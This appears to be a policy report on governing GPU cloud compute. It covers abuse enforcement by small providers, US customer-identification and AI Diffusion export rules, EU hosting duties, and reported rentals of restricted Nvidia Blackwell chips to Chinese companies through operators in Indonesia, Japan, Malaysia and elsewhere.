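Once the desk has identified the account, it can check sign-up details, payments, login addresses, and how much data the machine sent and where, all without opening the customer's files. It can also check GPU readings if the provider collects them. A mining program typically keeps the GPU busy for days, sends very little data and connects to a known mining service. A machine scanning the internet for weaknesses makes thousands of short connections. Either pattern, together with a complaint, would usually be enough for a decision.

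Illegal images are harder to detect, because a GPU making them gives much the same readings as one making advertisements, so somebody has to examine the files. SF Compute reserves the right to monitor customers' data to check that they follow its terms. GPUhub's *Custom Instance Agreement* goes further and treats a customer's refusal to be inspected as a breach. Customers can prevent either company from reading their data by encrypting it, but under GPUhub's terms, refusing inspection gives the company a reason to cut them off.

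TensorDock reserves the right to investigate violations but says it has "no obligation" to do so, probably to avoid liability for complaints it doesn't pursue. It may also report suspected crimes to the police. Solidus AI Tech, the company behind the AITECH network, warns in its *Compute Marketplace* policy that it may report violations to the authorities.

On Akash, independent hosts run the customers' programs, so they would have to do much of the screening. *Provider Content Moderation* (Murty, 2024) proposes a shared database of known offensive applications, sorted by region, which each host could adapt to its own rules. The proposal, from December 2024, is still a draft and has a target date of 31 December 2026. Hosts could use the database to block known applications, but a renter who wrote a new program or disguised an old one would probably get past it.

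Suspending an account works best when the harm depends on the machine staying online. Shutting down a server that is attacking a website stops the attack from that server. Suspension does less against a training run whose owner regularly saves checkpoints elsewhere. If the provider closes the account after forty days and the last checkpoint is an hour old, the customer loses an hour's work and can continue with another provider. Deleting the container may also destroy evidence that the police would have wanted.

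RunPod bars suspended users from opening a new account, according to ConductAtlas' *Ban on Re-Registration After Termination*. To enforce this, RunPod has to recognise the same person behind a new email address and payment method, which depends on an identity check it may not have made when they first signed up.

Customers suspended by mistake have few remedies. TensorDock promises that staff will review appeals, and it may restore an account if the customer fixes the problem and agrees to follow the rules. RunPod sends disputes to arbitration. It also caps its liability at $100 or six months of the customer's payments, whichever is less, according to the machine-written summary in ConductAtlas' *RunPod Terms of Service*. With liability capped this low, closing a doubtful account costs RunPod little beyond the lost rent, though that may be reason enough to leave the account open.

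None of the four providers in the table appears to publish how many complaints it receives, how many accounts it suspends or how often it contacts the police. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a strict policy leads to strict enforcement, or whether small providers respond more slowly than large ones.

### The US customer-identification proposal of January 2024

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring customer checks by US companies that sell "infrastructure as a service", meaning processing, storage or networks on which customers can run software they choose. The rule would have included free trials, with no general exemption for small firms. It would have applied to neoclouds and US resellers, and very probably to marketplaces such as Vast.ai.

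Each provider would have had to write a customer identification programme and use it to verify foreign customers. It would have collected each customer's name, address, email address, telephone number and means of payment, including any cryptocurrency wallet, and recorded when and from which IP addresses the customer used the account. Companies would have had to name their beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control them. The provider would have kept these records for two years after the account closed and certified its programme to Commerce every year. Although the duty concerned foreign customers, the provider would have had to ask every customer to find out who was foreign.

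The proposal would also have required a US provider to make sure that each of its foreign resellers ran a similar identification programme, give Commerce a copy of that programme on request, and cut off a reseller that didn't comply within 30 days. This would have identified many customers whom operators know only through a reseller's invoices. But the requirement depended on a US company being somewhere in the chain, so a Malaysian company that bought its own H100s and rented them out directly would have been outside the rule.

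A provider would also have had 15 days to tell Commerce after learning that a foreign customer's rental could result in the training of a large AI model useful for malicious cyber activity. Commerce left the technical threshold for later, but President Biden's executive order of October 2023, the basis for this duty, had set an interim threshold of more than 10²⁶ FLOP on a cluster capable of 10²⁰ FLOP per second. A cluster that fast would need about 100,000 H100s running at their peak 16-bit speed. At 40% of that speed, 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 70 million GPU-hours, which would cost well over $100 million at the contract prices of early 2026. Small providers would have had to identify their customers but would almost never have had a training run to report.

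Trade groups for hosting companies, including the Internet Infrastructure Coalition, objected that the cost would fall hardest on small firms. A hyperscaler already has compliance staff, but a small provider would have to buy verification services and protect a new set of personal records. Critics also argued that criminals would use stolen identities and that honest customers who valued privacy would move to foreign clouds.

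The cost objection is weaker for large rentals than for small ones. Stripe has sold automated checks of identity documents for about $1.50 each, which is trivial beside a $5,300 rental of eight H100s for a week but more than many gaming GPUs earn in an hour. Tracing a company's owners costs far more, because a person often has to do it. A rule that applied only above a certain amount of rented compute would have answered much of the objection, though customers could have split their orders to stay below the threshold.

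The comment period closed in April 2024, and Commerce does not appear to have issued a final rule by late 2026. In January 2025 President Trump revoked Biden's order, which removed the basis for the training reports. The identification duties rest on an order Trump signed in January 2021, which the revocation did not affect, so Commerce may still be able to complete that half of the proposal. No general US rule currently requires a GPU cloud to verify every foreign customer, though sanctions and export controls can make it unlawful to serve some of them.

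### Hosting duties in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, regulates how providers handle complaints. It counts a company that stores information at a customer's request as a hosting provider, so a GPU cloud that keeps customers' files almost certainly qualifies. The act also applies to companies outside the EU that have a substantial number of users there or direct their business there. These companies must appoint a legal representative in a member state.

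Under the act, every hosting provider must offer an electronic way to report illegal content and deal with reports promptly and fairly. When it removes content or suspends an account because of illegality or a breach of its terms, it must generally tell the customer why and how to challenge the decision. It must inform the authorities if it suspects a crime that threatens somebody's life or safety. TensorDock could not rely on its "no obligation" clause to ignore a proper report that fell under the act.

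The act forbids governments to impose a general duty on providers to monitor their customers. A provider is not liable for illegal material it doesn't know about, but it can lose that protection if it learns of the material and fails to act quickly. A complaint can count as knowledge if it is precise enough. A small provider therefore has a stronger reason to read its abuse mailbox than to search for illegal material itself.

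The act exempts companies with fewer than 50 staff, and either turnover or a balance sheet of no more than €10 million, from publishing yearly reports on their moderation decisions. They must still accept complaints and give reasons for suspensions. A provider renting out H100s at $3 an hour and 80% use would pass the turnover limit with roughly 500 of them. Because of the exemption, moderation figures for small providers will often remain unavailable in Europe.

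Peer marketplaces may also have to identify their professional hosts, much as Vast.ai already does for its data-centre label. Platforms on which consumers buy from traders must collect each trader's name, contact details, payment account and proof of identity, unless the platform is a small firm. This rule would not make renters any less anonymous, because it is meant to protect buyers from dishonest sellers.

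The act works best when outsiders can see the harm and report it, as with a fraudulent website or an illegal image online. Outsiders cannot see a training run on 512 rented H100s, and the act does not require the provider to ask what the run is for.

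## What the AI Diffusion Rule would have required of small overseas providers

The customer-identification proposal of January 2024 would not have covered a Malaysian cloud that owned its GPUs, but US export rules applied to the chips it bought, even if they were made in Taiwan. In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used those rules to regulate data centres almost everywhere. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, required a licence to send advanced AI chips to any country, but exempted many of the buyers that BIS considered low-risk. Sellers had previously needed a licence to send H100s to China and a few dozen other countries, but not to Malaysia.

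Companies were due to start complying with the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 May 2025. BIS announced two days earlier that it would not enforce the rule, so small providers never had to follow it.

### Three groups of countries

The first group consisted of the United States and 18 others: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. A small Norwegian cloud could have bought H100s without a licence if its ultimate parent was also from this group. It would have signed a one-time certificate promising not to pass the chips to companies from outside the group, and not to rent them to such companies for training the most advanced closed models. The seller would have had to send BIS the certificate only if the buyer's total reached 253 million TPP, or about 16,000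 H100s.

At the other extreme, BIS kept its restrictions on Country Group D:5 and Macau. It would normally refuse a licence for any buyer based there or owned by a company based there.

Malaysia belonged to the third group, which contained every country not in the first two. BIS gave each of these countries a total allocation of 790 million TPP for the three years from 2025 to 2027, equal to about 50,000 H100s. BIS would normally approve licences until a country reached its allocation, then refuse them. A government that gave the US government satisfactory security assurances could have its allocation raised by up to 100%.

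Companies could get more chips by becoming validated end users, which are buyers that BIS has approved in advance. BIS offered two kinds of status:

- Universal status was for companies from the first group, and would have let them build data centres in any country outside D:5 and Macau. They could put no more than 25% of their AI computing power outside the first group, and no more than 7% in any one country there. US companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States.
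- National status was open to companies from the third group as well, but each approval covered only one country. The limit per company and country was 633 million TPP in early 2025, or about 40,000 H100s, and rose to about 5.1 billion TPP in 2027, or 320,000 H100s.

BIS set the limits for National Validated End Users about 12 months behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need. Chips held by these companies did not count towards the country's allocation, so by 2027 one validated company in Malaysia could have held more than six times as many chips as BIS would license to all the unvalidated companies there together.

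### Buying 1,200 GPUs

A Malaysian provider could have used the low-volume exception to buy 1,200 H100s, with an aggregate TPP of about 19 million, without a licence. The exception let each buyer receive up to 26.9 million TPP per calendar year, or about 1,700 H100s.

Before the sale, the provider would have had to sign a statement that it had not used up its annual limit and would not pass the chips to a prohibited user or for a prohibited use. The seller would have had to send BIS a copy of the statement within 30 days of the export, and to tell BIS in advance about any shipment of 3.2 million TPP or more (just over 200 H100s). A provider that reached its annual limit would have had to report this itself. The exception didn't require guards, an audit or a list of customers.

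The restriction most likely to trouble a small buyer was that the chips had to come directly from an exporter, not through a distributor. The exception also didn't cover transfers within a country. A provider that usually bought its servers from a dealer in Kuala Lumpur would have needed a new supplier or a licence. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), which represents US chip companies, objected that manufacturers usually know who will use their AI servers even when a distributor handles the sale, because they have to discuss the network and power supply with the user before they can supply the right machines.

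The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also seems to have made a drafting error. Its *§ 740.29 License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* excludes only Macau and the D:5 countries. But BIS left the exception off a separate list of exceptions that sellers may use in Country Groups D:1 and D:4, which include Vietnam, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but not Malaysia. Read literally, the rule gave small buyers in those groups no exception.

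### Buying 3,000 GPUs

If the same provider had wanted 3,000 H100s in one year, the chips' aggregate TPP would have been about 47 million, well over the limit. The limit reset each calendar year, so the provider could have stayed within it by taking delivery of 1,700 in December and 1,300 in January. Otherwise it would have needed a licence or national validated status.

A licence applicant had to send BIS a purchase order and the aggregate TPP of the chips. The order could be conditional on BIS's approval, but it had to be for a real sale, and BIS would generally license no more than the quantity ordered. The licence would normally last one year. BIS could attach security conditions, but the rule did not automatically hold a licensed buyer to the standards for validated companies. The 3,000 GPUs would have used 6% of Malaysia's allocation, so the provider would probably have received a licence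 if it applied early. Its plans for 2026 or 2027 were at greater risk, because other buyers might have used up the rest of the allocation by then.

A provider would have needed only one approval for national status and could then have kept buying chips up to the company limit, but it would have had to do much more to qualify.

| Area | Main conditions for national validated status |
|---|---|
| Ownership | No ties to the military or military-intelligence bodies named in US export rules; report shares and debts held by companies from D:5 countries |
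| Suppliers | No dependence on advanced AI chips or networking equipment from D:5 companies |
| Staff | Vet everybody with unescorted access; exclude people who have worked for a D:5 government, military or intelligence service |
| Building | No windows in the server area; a patrol day and night, or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response |
| Cybersecurity | Meet FedRAMP High, a strict US government standard for cloud services, with a yearly outside audit; keep logs of how customers use the service |
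| Location | Show that the chips are still in the country, for example by timing signals to nearby secure servers |
| Reporting | Twice a year, send BIS an inventory of chips and a list of current customers; keep records for five years and allow inspections |

The provider had until 15 January 2026 to meet the requirements for staff, buildings and cybersecurity. It might also have had to wait for its government. One part of the rule made an arrangement between Washington and the host country a condition of national status, but elsewhere BIS wrote only that it might seek assurances.

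Several of these conditions would have been awkward for a small cloud in a rented data hall. The owner of the chips had to apply, and any other company operating them needed national status too. A landlord that handled physical security had to give BIS written assurances. The logging requirement would also have been hard to meet on bare-metal servers, where the provider can record little of what its customers do.

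BIS would have received the customer list only from validated companies, so it would not have learned the names of the customers using the 1,200 GPUs bought under the exception. The list could otherwise have been the most useful condition for compute governance, because BIS could have seen from it who was renting from small overseas providers.

### Chinese customers and advanced models

BIS treated a Chinese owner differently from a Chinese customer. If the Malaysian provider's ultimate parent had been headquartered in China, the provider could not have used the exception or obtained national status, and BIS would normally have refused it a licence. BIS did not define "headquartered", and the Semiconductor Industry Association asked for a definition and a way for companies to confirm where a buyer's controlling headquarters was.

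A Malaysian-owned provider with Chinese customers had far more freedom, because the statement it signed under the exception included nothing about renting. A Chinese company could have rented all 1,200 GPUs to train an ordinary commercial model, though general US bans on military and weapons uses still applied.

If the provider had national status, it needed BIS's permission to train a closed model in Malaysia with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, whoever the customer was. It could fine-tune such a model (train it further once finished) using up to 25% of the original computation. It could also rent GPUs for inference (running finished models) to Chinese companies other than military and intelligence bodies. BIS wrote that it would forbid inference rentals abroad only if it put equivalent limits on data centres in the United States.

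Another part of the rule applied to all providers, however they had bought their chips. It controlled the weights of advanced closed models, which are the numbers a model learns in training. BIS claimed authority even over weights that a foreign company had produced abroad, if the company had used chips subject to US rules. Sending such weights to a Chinese company would have required a licence, which BIS would normally have refused. BIS also warned providers that if they helped train such a model for a customer from outside the first group, they could be aiding an export violation. Providers were supposed to ask whether the customer planned to export the weights.

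These controls would hardly have affected a small provider. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would have taken nearly seven years on 1,200 H100s running at 40% of peak speed, and more than two and a half years on 3,000. BIS also exempted published weights and any closed model less capable than the best open one, so the threshold would have risen as open models improved.

The Semiconductor Industry Association acknowledged that companies can use AI computing power without having the chips themselves, and argued that chipmakers could not control this. BIS had barred Chinese owners from the Malaysian provider's purchases, but left most of its rental business open to Chinese customers.

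### Who would have gained, and at what cost

BIS presented the rule as a light burden on small buyers that would also let it trace large ones. A White House fact sheet issued with the rule said the overwhelming majority of orders were for no more than about 1,700 GPUs. BIS pointed out that Chinese companies had bought chips through subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries and could keep doing so as long as licences applied only in some places. A worldwide requirement would show BIS where the large clusters were and who owned them.

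BIS expected the rule to add only 800 submissions, and estimated that a submission in its licensing system takes about half an hour on average. The time estimate covers filling in forms, but not guards, audits or staff vetting.

Nvidia vice-president Ned Finkle called the rule "misguided" on the day of its release and complained that it would control technology already found in gaming PCs. The Semiconductor Industry Association argued that the rule would require so much monitoring and record-keeping that foreign customers would turn to non-US suppliers, and it doubted that BIS had the staff to enforce it. The association's members sell chips, so they had a financial interest in fewer limits.

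The cost argument is weak for the provider with 1,200 GPUs, which had to sign a statement and perhaps change supplier, but stronger for the provider with 3,000. Renting out 3,000 H100s 80% of the time at $2 per GPU-hour, roughly the price of a one-year contract in early 2025, would bring in about $42 million a year. If meeting the conditions for national status cost an illustrative $3 million a year, that would be 7% of revenue. A company with 40,000 GPUs would have much the same audits and paperwork but about 13 times the revenue. The provider with 3,000 GPUs would probably have preferred a licence to national status while Malaysia's allocation lasted.

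The association also warned that universal status would create a "global oligopoly" of a few large clouds, and the rule's limits give this some support. A US company with computing power equal to a million H100s could have put 7% of it, or 70,000, in Malaysia, which is more than the country's whole allocation of 50,000. A Malaysian firm that had outgrown the exception would have had to compete for part of that allocation or meet the conditions for national status. BIS planned to count only licensed chips against the allocation, so the US company would apparently have used none of it. The association's claim that one hyperscaler could use up a country's allocation therefore seems to hold only for a hyperscaler without validated status.

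Some objections concerned the country groups themselves. India received the same allocation as Luxembourg. The association complained that the first group left out more than twenty NATO allies, including Poland and Czechia. It actually left out 19 of NATO's 32 members, but the objection still holds, because a Polish cloud would have faced the same limits as a Malaysian one.

The association also considered the low-volume exception too small. BIS had fixed the limit in TPP, but the TPP of some manufacturers' products had risen almost fourfold in two years. A B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so the limit that allowed 1,700 H100s would have allowed only about 750 B200s.

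### Could separate buyers have reused the exception?

Others feared the limit was too generous, because many small purchases could add up to a very large one. Reuters reported in April 2025 that Trump administration officials were considering lowering the limit to about 500 H100s.

The wording of the exception supports much of this concern. BIS applied the limit of 1,700 H100s a year to each ultimate owner, so a company with ten subsidiaries had a single limit, but ten separately owned companies could have bought 17,000 between them. BIS set no maximum number of buyers per country, and according to the White House fact sheet, these purchases did not count towards the national allocation. Thirty separately owned Malaysian companies could therefore have bought more than 50,000 H100s in one year without using any of the country's allocation.

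The providers could also have put their machines in the same building and rented them to the same customer. The exception did not authorise them to sell the machines to one another, so pooling the machines under one owner would have required a licence. But an aggregator such as Hyperbolic could have pooled them by renting from all the providers.

BIS allowed an owner from the first group to count its chips against the limit of the company that would operate them, so one owner could use more than one limit. On a plain reading, a Japanese leasing firm could have placed 1,700 H100s with each of ten Malaysian operators every year, as long as the operators had not used up their own limits.

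One person who secretly owned ten companies could not lawfully have done the same, because the companies would have shared one limit and at least nine of their statements would have been false. BIS would have received those statements and might have noticed ten new firms buying the same servers in the same month. But the statements did not have to include the address of the data centre or the names of its customers, so BIS would have had to use shipping or company records to find any connection between the buyers. Companies that really were separate would have had no reason to hide that they served the same customer, because the exception allowed it.

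### Non-enforcement and the withdrawn replacement

On 13 May 2025, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule, tell its officials not to enforce it in the meantime, and issue a replacement "in the future", according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. BIS called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and said it would hold back American innovation, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. The same day, BIS issued guidance on preventing the diversion of chips and a policy statement on using them to train AI models, as Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) reports.

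The announcement did not repeal the rule, which stayed in the published regulations. The law firm Pillsbury wrote that companies had to judge for themselves how much risk to take. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the head of the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, to decide whether the press release was itself a rule. If it was, Commerce should have submitted it to Congress.

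BIS sent a final rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 (Chemical Facility Security News, *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB*, 2026). Its published plan was to rescind "portions" of the AI Diffusion Rule and replace them with a simpler framework. BIS withdrew the draft about two weeks later (Chemical Facility Security News, *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule*, 2026), so the AI Diffusion Rule remained in the regulations, still unenforced.

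## Restricted chips rented to Chinese companies through overseas operators

While BIS left the AI Diffusion Rule unenforced, a company in Indonesia, Thailand or Japan could buy any number of Nvidia's best chips without a US licence, provided that neither it nor its ultimate parent was headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. It could then rent them to a company in Beijing or Shanghai. Chinese customers mostly wanted Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which succeeded the H100 and includes the B200 and B300. Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 racks combine 72 Blackwell GPUs with processors of Nvidia's own design. Newspapers reported several such rentals before the law changed on 19 November 2026, relying heavily on anonymous sources.

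### INF Tech's servers in Jakarta

In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal traced 32 GB200 racks from California to INF Tech, a Shanghai startup that develops AI for finance and health. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* reports that Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres, a Californian server maker. Aivres sold the finished racks for about $100 million to Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, an Indonesian telecoms company, which had installed them in Jakarta by October 2025. Each rack holds 72 GPUs, so Indosat got 2,304 GPUs for about $43,000 each. The rent INF Tech pays does not appear to be public.

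According to the Journal's sources, Aivres found Indosat a customer, INF Tech, and Indosat bought the racks only after INF Tech had signed. Aivres therefore acted as a broker as well as a server maker. INF Tech's founder, Qi Yuan, is an American citizen who heads the AI institute at Fudan University in Shanghai, and representatives of the university reportedly took part in the negotiations. PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia* describes them as Yuan's representatives, who may be the same people. PC Gamer also reports, mistakenly, that the servers ended up in China. The error matters because sending them there would have required a licence that BIS would almost certainly have refused.

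If the Journal's sources are right, Aivres knew which chips were involved, who was buying them and who would use them before anything shipped. Inspur, a Chinese server company, owns a third of Aivres's parent. In 2023 the US government put Inspur on the Entity List, BIS's list of organisations that need a licence to receive US goods, over claims that it had worked on military supercomputers. Aivres is not on the list, does not publish its ownership structure and did not answer the Journal's questions. BIS extended the Entity List in September 2025 to companies at least half owned by listed ones, but suspended that extension for a year in November. A one-third stake would have been below the threshold anyway. However, Asia Times, drawing on a New York Times investigation of September 2026, calls Aivres a subsidiary of Inspur, which would mean much closer control.

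Indosat knew INF Tech's name from the contract and could have asked who owned it. Indosat's chief executive, Vikram Sinha, told the Journal that all foreign customers are subject to the same regulation, "whether it is a U.S. company or a China company". INF Tech would have passed a check against the US lists, since neither it nor Fudan was on the Entity List. INF Tech said that it does no research with military applications and complies with US export controls. Indosat could measure how heavily the servers were used, but it would have had trouble verifying what the models were for.

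Nvidia said its compliance team evaluates and clears its partners before they receive hardware. This review covers Aivres and Indosat, but not necessarily the customer renting the machines. Nobody in the chain had to tell BIS about INF Tech, because no step needed a licence.

Thea Kendler, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department under President Biden, told the Journal that the AI Diffusion Rule would have given the government a chance to scrutinise the customers. Tom's Hardware writes that the rule would have prevented the deal, which is probably too strong. The racks' aggregate TPP of about 83 million was three times the yearly limit of the low-volume exception, so Indosat would have needed approval from BIS, which could have refused it or barred Indosat from renting to Chinese companies. But the rule didn't generally ban such rentals, and the racks would have used only about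 a tenth of Indonesia's allocation.

### Tencent's chips in Osaka and Sydney

Datasection, a Tokyo company, worked in marketing technology until it moved into AI data centres. In late 2025 the Financial Times reported that the only customer using its B200s near Osaka was Tencent, the Chinese company behind WeChat. According to *Японское неооблако Datasection предоставит китайской Tencent десятки тысяч подсанкционных чипов NVIDIA B200/B300*, on the Russian trade site ServerNews, Datasection signed a $406 million contract in July 2025 with a customer it called one of the world's largest cloud providers, and agreed to pay $272 million for 5,000 B200s. The machines arrived in August. An $800 million contract followed for a second site, in Sydney, where the first 10,000 B300s were to cost $521 million.

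The two contracts total about $1.2 billion, which matches the Financial Times text quoted in Wccftech's *China Tencent Gains Access to NVIDIA Blackwell AI Chips*. ServerNews mentions both a three-year reservation and a five-year contract with an option for two more years. For Osaka, the price works out to about $3.10 per GPU-hour over three years, or $1.85 over five.

DIGITIMES reports that the Taiwanese manufacturer Inventec supplies Datasection's servers. In May 2026 Datasection ordered 635 more servers with a total of 5,080 B300s from Compal, another Taiwanese company, for $325 million, according to w.media's *Japan's Datasection bets on dominance with GPU supercluster ambitions*.

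Tencent rents from Datasection through NauNau Japan, a Tokyo business partner. Datasection's accounts for the year to March 2026 list NauNau as the major customer. NauNau brought in 30.5 billion yen (roughly $200 million), essentially all of Datasection's revenue from AI infrastructure. ServerNews describes the intermediary as a way to protect data. Anyone who checked only Datasection's direct customer would have found a Japanese company.

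| Role | INF Tech deal | Tencent deal | What a company in this role could have known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | Nvidia | Nvidia | The operator and the site; the renter only by asking |
| Server maker | Aivres | Inventec, later Compal | The operator and the delivery address; Aivres also knew the renter |
| Operator | Indosat | Datasection | The site, the power use and the direct customer |
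| Intermediary | Aivres | NauNau Japan | Both the operator and the renter |
| User | INF Tech | Tencent, according to the Financial Times | Everything, including the purpose |

Datasection almost certainly knows who its end customer is, since it describes the customer as one of the world's largest cloud providers, but it cites confidentiality. When Barron's asked about Tencent, Datasection's chief executive, Norihiko Ishihara, answered "I don't say yes; I don't say no", according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Blackwell Chips Reach China's Tencent Via Japanese Cloud Service*. Barron's source learned of the connection through business dealings in Japan, according to Stocktwits' article of the same title.

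All the parties told the Financial Times that they were obeying the law. Datasection added that Nvidia and the US Commerce Department had approved its use of the chips. If so, American officials had an opportunity to ask about the customer. It isn't clear what the approval consisted of, since a Japanese company needed no licence to buy the chips.

ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, made a similar arrangement in Norway without an outside intermediary. Its Singapore subsidiary, Spring (SG), rents more than 2,000 B200s from the British neocloud Nscale, according to a company filing cited in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026). Spring provided 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025. Nscale's documents for its planned US share sale did not mention ByteDance directly, and a supporting document listed Spring only as a significant customer. An operator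 is likely to look closely at a customer that provides most of its revenue, but outsiders may still see only the subsidiary's name.

### Moonshot in Thailand and Europe

Moonshot AI, a Beijing company that develops the Kimi models, released Kimi K3 in July 2026. On 22 July, Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused the company of copying abilities from Anthropic's Fable model and of using GB300s, Chiacu reported for Reuters. According to The Next Web's *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3*, he said Moonshot had "acquired GB300-equipped servers" and had "accessed GB300s in Thailand", probably to train its models.

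US law treats acquiring servers differently from using them remotely. A company headquartered in Beijing needed a US licence to acquire the servers, even in Thailand. If a Thai operator owned them and Moonshot only logged in, the rental was probably lawful. The Next Web took Kratsios to be alleging a breach of export controls, while OODA Loop's *Moonshot AI Plans Larger Model Despite US Chip Restrictions* points out that Chinese access to Nvidia chips in Thailand might have been permitted. Kratsios, as quoted, did not name the operator or say how many chips were involved, so outsiders cannot reconstruct this case as they can the one in Jakarta.

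The Information's sources said instead that Moonshot used Blackwell chips that two Chinese firms held in their own data centres. Tom's Hardware's *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* reports that this would have got round both US export controls and Chinese import controls. Both accounts could be true if Moonshot used chips in both places. Schwartz's *U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies' Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations* reports that BIS confirmed it was formally investigating Chinese companies' access to advanced US chips, and that officials had begun preliminary discussions about adding Moonshot to the Entity List.

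In early November CNBC reported, citing four unnamed sources, that Moonshot had talked to neoclouds about renting Blackwell GPUs in European data centres, in clusters of 8,000 or more. According to Infobae's *El laboratorio chino Moonshot buscó alquilar en Europa chips de Nvidia* (2026), two of the sources said Moonshot mainly wanted the chips for inference, and a third knew of interest in training too. None of the sources said a deal had closed. The interest in inference makes sense because Moonshot had stopped taking new subscriptions around the launch of Kimi K3 to save computing power for existing users, as UA.News' *Moonshot AI sought access to Nvidia Blackwell chips in Europe* reports.

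One source said the proposal would have Moonshot pay 30 to 50% more upfront than a non-Chinese customer. Operators and their lenders wanted the extra money in case the United States banned such rentals mid-contract. Nvidia was already telling its cloud partners to keep Chinese customers below half of their business, and BIS's new licence requirement took effect two weeks after the CNBC report. *NVIDIA reportedly halts AI server shipments to Malaysia* (Liew, 2026) reports that by 27 November Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia.

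### The largest leases

China's largest technology companies have arranged to rent far more GPUs than INF Tech's 2,304. In 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that ByteDance planned to use about 36,000 B200s in Malaysia, in 500 racks worth around $2.5 billion. Aolani Cloud would own and run them, and Aivres would again supply the servers. At 40% of peak 16-bit speed, ByteDance's cluster would complete 10²⁶ FLOP in about five weeks, while INF Tech's would take a year and a half.

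A group of investors set up Aolani in late 2023 under a Cayman Islands holding company. Aolani told the Journal that it had about $100 million of hardware. The new cluster would multiply that by 25, and Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator* says it isn't clear who is paying. ByteDance had been renting H100s from Aolani since February 2025 and was also considering more than 7,000 B200s in Indonesia.

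Alibaba also rents chips abroad. The New York Times found that Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion of technology to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026, including more than $3 billion of computers with Blackwell chips. It also found that Chinese customers, including ByteDance and Alibaba, ultimately used the servers. Indosat's order was about 3% of the Blackwell total.

Some investors bought servers to meet this demand. *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs* (Huang and Lin, 2025) describes a fund that signed up customers in China, Singapore and Indonesia and then bought hundreds of Nvidia servers for a data centre in Malaysia. Adam Ooi, who put $5 million into the fund, said it had persuaded him to move fast "before the rules tighten up".

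### Why lawyers thought the rentals lawful

US export controls cover shipments and transmissions out of the United States, shipments of US-controlled goods between other countries, and transfers of those goods to a new user within a foreign country. When an engineer in Shanghai logs in to a server in Jakarta, the server does not move. In a January 2009 advisory opinion, BIS told a company that providing computing capacity is not in itself subject to the export rules, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. Under the opinion, a provider that also sent the customer controlled software would be exporting that software, and Americans still could not knowingly help a foreign weapons programme.

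The opinion covered the rental service, not the earlier sale of chips to the provider. BIS tightened the rules for those sales in October 2023. Until then, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia could buy restricted chips without a licence. The new rule required a licence for shipments almost anywhere in the world if the chips were "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau. ByteDance's Singapore subsidiary therefore needed a licence to buy B200s, but it could rent them from Nscale.

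Indosat bought the racks in Jakarta only once INF Tech had agreed to rent them, so in ordinary English they were arguably "for" INF Tech. Lawyers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal nevertheless thought the arrangement complied with the rules. US export rules define an end user as the person abroad who receives and ultimately uses an item. On the usual reading, INF Tech is not the end user because it uses the GPUs without receiving them. The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia* reports a similar argument from Aolani, which said that its customers do not own the chips or have claims over them.

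An Nvidia spokesman told the Journal that the rules allow such clouds outside controlled countries "by design". Nvidia has an interest in that interpretation, but some evidence supports it. When BIS published the October 2023 rule, it asked the public how it should deal with Chinese access to AI computing through cloud providers, which suggests it did not think it had already banned such access. Nvidia's interpretation is weakest where an operator buys a cluster for one customer and commits it to that customer for most of the chips' useful life, because the rental then has nearly the same economic effect as a purchase. BIS does not appear to have tested the broader reading in an enforcement case.

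In its policy statement of 13 May 2025, BIS came closer to restricting rental. It warned that a supplier might need a licence to send chips to a foreign cloud if it knew the cloud would use the chips to train models for a company headquartered in China or another D:5 country, and that the models would be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The same could apply to a cloud that already had the chips, and to Americans who helped with the training. Under the export rules, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, so a supplier could not protect itself by refusing to ask. But an operator that rented chips to INF Tech for financial modelling, with no sign of a military purpose, seemed to be within the law. In guidance on diversion issued the same day, BIS told suppliers to check who owned a new buyer and whether its data centre could power and cool the chips.

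BIS guidance of 31 May 2026 again addressed the overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies, which already needed a licence to receive restricted chips, as their parents did. Renting chips remained a separate matter from receiving them, and reports on Moonshot's European talks more than five months later still described remote access as largely beyond US regulators' reach. The House of Representatives had passed the Remote Access Security Act to change this in January 2026, but the Senate had not voted on it, and BIS eventually acted without waiting for the bill.

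### Should rental have been allowed?

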